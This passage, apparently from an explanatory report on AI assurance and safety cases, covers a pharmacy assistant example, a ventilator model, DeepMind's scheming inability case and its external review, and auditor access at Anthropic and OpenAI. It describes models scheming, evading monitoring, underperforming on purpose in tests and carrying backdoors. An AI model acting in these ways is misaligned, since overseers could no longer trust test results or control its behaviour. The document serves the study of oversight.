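The explanation supports its sub-claim least. It showed the engineers what to fix, but they also need to test the repaired assistant on a fresh sample of leaflets. The audit is also weak evidence, because its methods miss half of all planted objectives.

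Even if all four sub-claims are true, the top claim follows only if the pharmacy has thought of every serious danger. For instance, customers who like the assistant might stop talking to pharmacists, who might have noticed that a customer looked ill. No test of the assistant's answers would reveal this. The pharmacy therefore needs a fifth claim, that its list of dangers is complete, and evidence for it.

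Confidence in the top claim is usually lower than confidence in any one part. If the pharmacy is 95% sure of each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25% (5 × 5%), so it can be only 75% sure that all five are true.

Some risk remains even if they are. With 100,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means ten conversations with dangerous advice. Safety engineers call this the residual risk, and somebody at the pharmacy has to decide whether to accept it or pay for further precautions.

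Teams that each approve their own part of a system can also miss a danger that involves several parts. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot for the US military. A safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, and a security team checks the software for familiar weaknesses. Neither considers that an enemy could show the robot a pattern designed to make it move dangerously.

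### Explanations in a medical safety case

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) builds part of a safety case for a real model and examines where explanations fit into it. The model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long raises the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety case's top claim is that the model meets the requirement for timely predictions.

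The researchers chose a neural network because it distinguished ready from unready patients much better than the readable models they tried. It scored 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. This is some evidence against Rudin's view that a readable model can usually match an opaque one, although a more carefully built readable model might have done better. They then used explanations for three purposes.

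- To choose the training data, they trained one network with and one without patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. They took a case that the first network got wrong and the second got right, and estimated how much each training example had contributed to the error. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients of this kind, so the researchers left the whole group out.
- To check that the predictions made medical sense, they averaged feature attributions over the dataset. The patient's level of sedation, the oxygen supply and the ventilator's mode came top, as doctors would expect. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero.
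- To check robustness, they looked for changes to one patient's data that would reverse the prediction. Each of the three examples they found changed at least five of the 25 features.

Each result is useful but limited. One wrong prediction is a weak basis for a decision about training data. Attributions can look sensible in a flawed model, as Hall and colleagues found with credit-card defaults. Finding three ways to reverse a prediction does not prove that no smaller change would reverse it.

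Jia and colleagues accept that one patient is not enough to show robustness. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient for assurance, and that their evidence would not justify using the model on patients without further work, which will often include clinical trials. One reason is that these methods describe what a model does but don't show that it is right to do so. McDermid and colleagues argue that when a model gives a feature great weight, the reasons lie in the developers' choices of training data and of what to reward, and that the developers should be able to defend those choices.

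### DeepMind's case about scheming

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend), even if its goals were bad. The company did not try to show that the model's goals were acceptable.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it) and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
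2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm.

The logic is sound, because if harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests of the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praised the case for stating its argument unusually clearly, but found serious problems with both premises.

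DeepMind had supported the first premise partly by claiming that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled at avoiding detection. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary checks on an important system without anyone needing to avoid detection.

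Both events were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But a misaligned model with the right access could make such a change deliberately, so the CrowdStrike example seriously weakens the premise.

The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported a narrow version of the second premise, namely that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed. The tests only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use, because it might have underperformed on purpose or might do better with tools and information that the tests did not provide.

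Other criticisms concerned what the case left unstated.

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm" precisely.
- It did not specify whether the case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- The case was about "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- DeepMind listed some defeaters itself, but did not estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable.
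- It expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but set no measurable limit. Meanwhile, developers try to improve abilities such as planning and awareness of context because they make models more useful, and these improvements could invalidate the case.

The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision. If it was research, several of these omissions matter less, and the reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field. Six people spent about four person-months in total on the review, with little contact with DeepMind.

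### Evidence from the whole of development

One of the reviewers' broader objections was that DeepMind had assured only the finished product, not the process that produced it. Feakins and colleagues make a similar objection to safety cases for frontier AI in general. Most of these cases, they argue, present a model as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Engineers, by contrast, consider an aeroplane safe because they made decisions throughout its design that reduced the chance of harm, and testing is only one of the steps.

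Feakins and colleagues want developers to list hazards early, record what they do about each one, and state how much risk remains and who has accepted it. In one of their examples, a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse such requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds more safeguards and documents the remaining risk. In another example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, which leaves a risk that somebody still has to accept or reduce further.

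A risk assessment normally combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems to produce an unlimited risk. British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

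The comparison with aeroplanes is limited because engineers can calculate how a stronger wing will behave, but developers cannot calculate how a change to the training data will alter what a model does. They will often have to test the changed model, which brings back the problems of testing. For some claims, however, a record of development is the only good evidence. For instance, the pharmacy would need to know how the developer collected the training data to confirm that it contained no customer's records.

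Another danger is that companies will write safety cases only to satisfy a requirement, a practice safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence, provided the work begins early enough to change the design.

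### The contents of a complete account

Many criticisms of DeepMind's case concern missing information, so they help show what an account of a model should contain. A complete account has to cover every question that the decision to use the model depends on, and identify those that nobody can yet answer.

| Content | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and surrounding system | What does the account apply to? | A digital fingerprint of the weights; a list of prompts, filters, tools, memory, software and hardware |
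| Intended use and expected inputs | Who will use the system, for what, and how often will each kind of input occur? | Records from a pilot or an earlier model; a list of excluded uses |
| Specification | What counts as a failure? | Written requirements that different experts apply in the same way |
| Measured performance | How often does the system fail? | Random samples from the expected inputs, with an upper bound and the judges' error rate |
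| Bias | Do decisions or errors differ between groups? | Results for each group, with a reason for the choice of fairness measure |
| Vulnerabilities | What did people search for, and how likely were they to find it? | Methods, effort and access; detection rates on known faults |
| Mechanism | Why does the model behave as it does, and how much remains unexplained? | Experiments on its internals, with the unexplained part measured |
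| Training data and history | What could the model have learned, and who could have tampered with it? | Data sources and filtering; training procedure; access records; past incidents |
| Monitoring after release | Does the system still behave as expected? | Failures in use, with an estimate of how many the monitors miss |
| Expiry | When does the account stop applying? | A date and measurable conditions |

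The first three entries determine what the others mean. A failure rate of one in 10,000 is meaningless unless the reader knows which system failed, on what inputs and by what standard. The hardware belongs in the first entry because it can change a network's output, as Szász and colleagues showed with the backdoors they built.

Proofs and local explanations have no rows of their own because they can support several entries. A proof can replace a sample when the specification and the set of inputs are precise enough, and it can also rule out certain attacks. A local explanation can help investigate a failure in testing or after release. The company may also owe one to the person affected, regardless of how much it contributes to assurance.

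The entry on training data has to cover more than the sources. Jia and colleagues want developers to show that their data is in the right format, complete, accurate, relevant and balanced. Accurate data can still mislead models, as the pneumonia records did about asthma.

A bank could fill in most of this table for the loan-scoring model, which has few inputs and a written policy to meet. The largest gap would be in the entry on bias, because refused applicants have no repayment record. For the assistant, nearly every entry would have gaps, and the entry on mechanism would be mostly empty. The pharmacy might still reasonably use the assistant if pharmacists reviewed its riskier answers and the other evidence was strong.

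The account also needs to expire. Kapusta and colleagues recommend checking a system again at regular intervals and after significant events, because assurance lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. For the pharmacy, these events would include an update to the model, a new tool, a newly published attack, or a new group of users, such as parents asking about doses for children.

Failures in use can also serve as a trigger. At the failure rate the pharmacy has accepted, it should expect an average of ten failures a month, and 16 or more in about one month in 20. The pharmacy could decide in advance to suspend its top claim if monitors find 16 or more in a month. If the monitors catch only half of all failures, the threshold should be about ten.

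### Comparison with a system card

When developers release a new frontier model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model and its safety test results. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) draws on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026. The card covers part of the model's history, including when an early version became available inside Anthropic (24 February, six weeks before the announcement).

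It also reports tests on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards. In one trial, Anthropic compared people who used such a version for work on virology protocols with people who used an older model or no AI. Anthropic also used helpful-only versions to measure raw ability at evading safeguards and running influence operations. These tests help estimate how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed. Measuring how often the safeguards fail requires tests of the version that customers receive.

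Some of what is missing could not be in any developer's card. An Anthropic partner would have to describe its own use of the model, write its own specification and document the software it connects to the model. A card published at release also cannot contain the results of later monitoring. Customers could combine their own evidence with a safety case for the model itself, but frontier developers do not currently provide such safety cases, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

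Measured results can also lack the estimate a reader most needs. Anthropic's figure for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, does little to help a reader decide how much to adjust the other test results.

Internal use is another gap, because a developer's staff may give a model access to training code and safety tests before anyone outside the company has examined the model. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a separate report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. For each threat, the report would cover means (what the model can do), motive (signs that it might misbehave) and opportunity (its permissions and supervision). A confidential annex for regulators would apply the same headings to employees who might misuse the model. But the proposal leaves out honest mistakes, such as wrong code written when a task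 is too hard for the model, so the developer would still have to report these elsewhere.

### Whether the decision-makers understand the case

A company may have a thorough safety case that the person approving the release does not understand. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in their August 2026 proposal that this evidence is becoming less reliable, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can write a coherent document that no human has thought through. They propose two additional documents.

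The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the safety case should be believed. It has to show that the argument is consistent, rests on evidence and agrees with outside knowledge, or explain why it doesn't. It also has to identify the argument's simplifications and show that each is close enough to the truth for the decision. For instance, the pharmacy's test treats conversations as independent of one another. This is not strictly true, but it may do little harm if most customers use the assistant only once.

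The second is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand the case well enough to decide. The evidence comes from testing whether they can explain the case, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. An examiner might ask the pharmacy's manager what would happen if engineers gave the assistant a memory shared between customers. A manager who understands the case would predict that private information could pass through the memory, so the proof about the access software would no longer be enough. The decision-maker also has to list what they do not understand and state whether it matters.

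Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They used DeepMind's argument as part of the company's safety case. The exercise led them to change the case by withdrawing an inherited argument about oversight. That is promising, but the researchers played the roles themselves. They also devised tests for decision-makers but did not give them to any, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from good preparation. When the stakes are very high, the details may also be too much for one person, so the understanding would have to be spread across a team.

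### Who can check the account

Developers have an interest in a favourable account, so other people need to be able to check it. How much they can check depends on their access. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) draws on a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues that adds "outside-the-box" access to the black-box and white-box kinds. Outside-the-box access covers the system's context, including its training data.

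| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Performance, bias and some vulnerabilities |
| White-box | The weights, and ideally the source code and training procedure | Also the mechanism, and whether further training removes the safeguards |
| Outside-the-box | Training data and other information about the system's context | Also the data and history, and possibly the developer's own incidents and monitoring |

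A researcher who wants to compare a lender's decisions about men and women may need access only to a good sample of those decisions. Other cases require access to more than one company. The pharmacy, for example, controls the filters and the records, while another company controls the model.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had increasing access to Anthropic. In May 2026, it published an outside review of the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of models automating AI research (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of their questions. The reviewers had far more information than the public, but they still depended largely on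 what Anthropic chose to provide.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It wants outsiders to examine this information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

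METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows the effect of this power. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help its competitors.

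METR had the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which is better than silent redaction, but they still cannot weigh the redacted evidence themselves. This matters because, as METR notes, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

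Some critics doubt that METR can be an effective check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparably close ties to a client would usually have to withdraw from an audit.

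Anthropic agrees that evaluators need independence, by which it means that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That definition does not cover friendships. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. SE Gyges wrote in September, before the team began work. METR's willingness to publicise the redactions in November is some evidence of independence, but it does not show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model.

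OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged external tests in areas such as scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage for the model's July 2026 system card, and compared it with recent models and pre-release versions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work as embedded assessors. They publish independently, but each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A danger outside all four scopes could go unexamined, and a delayed finding might appear only after the model is in wide use.

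According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Repeatable tests would reduce the need to trust any one evaluator, since a second team could run them and compare the results. But if a company keeps the evidence secret, the second team would need the same access as the first.
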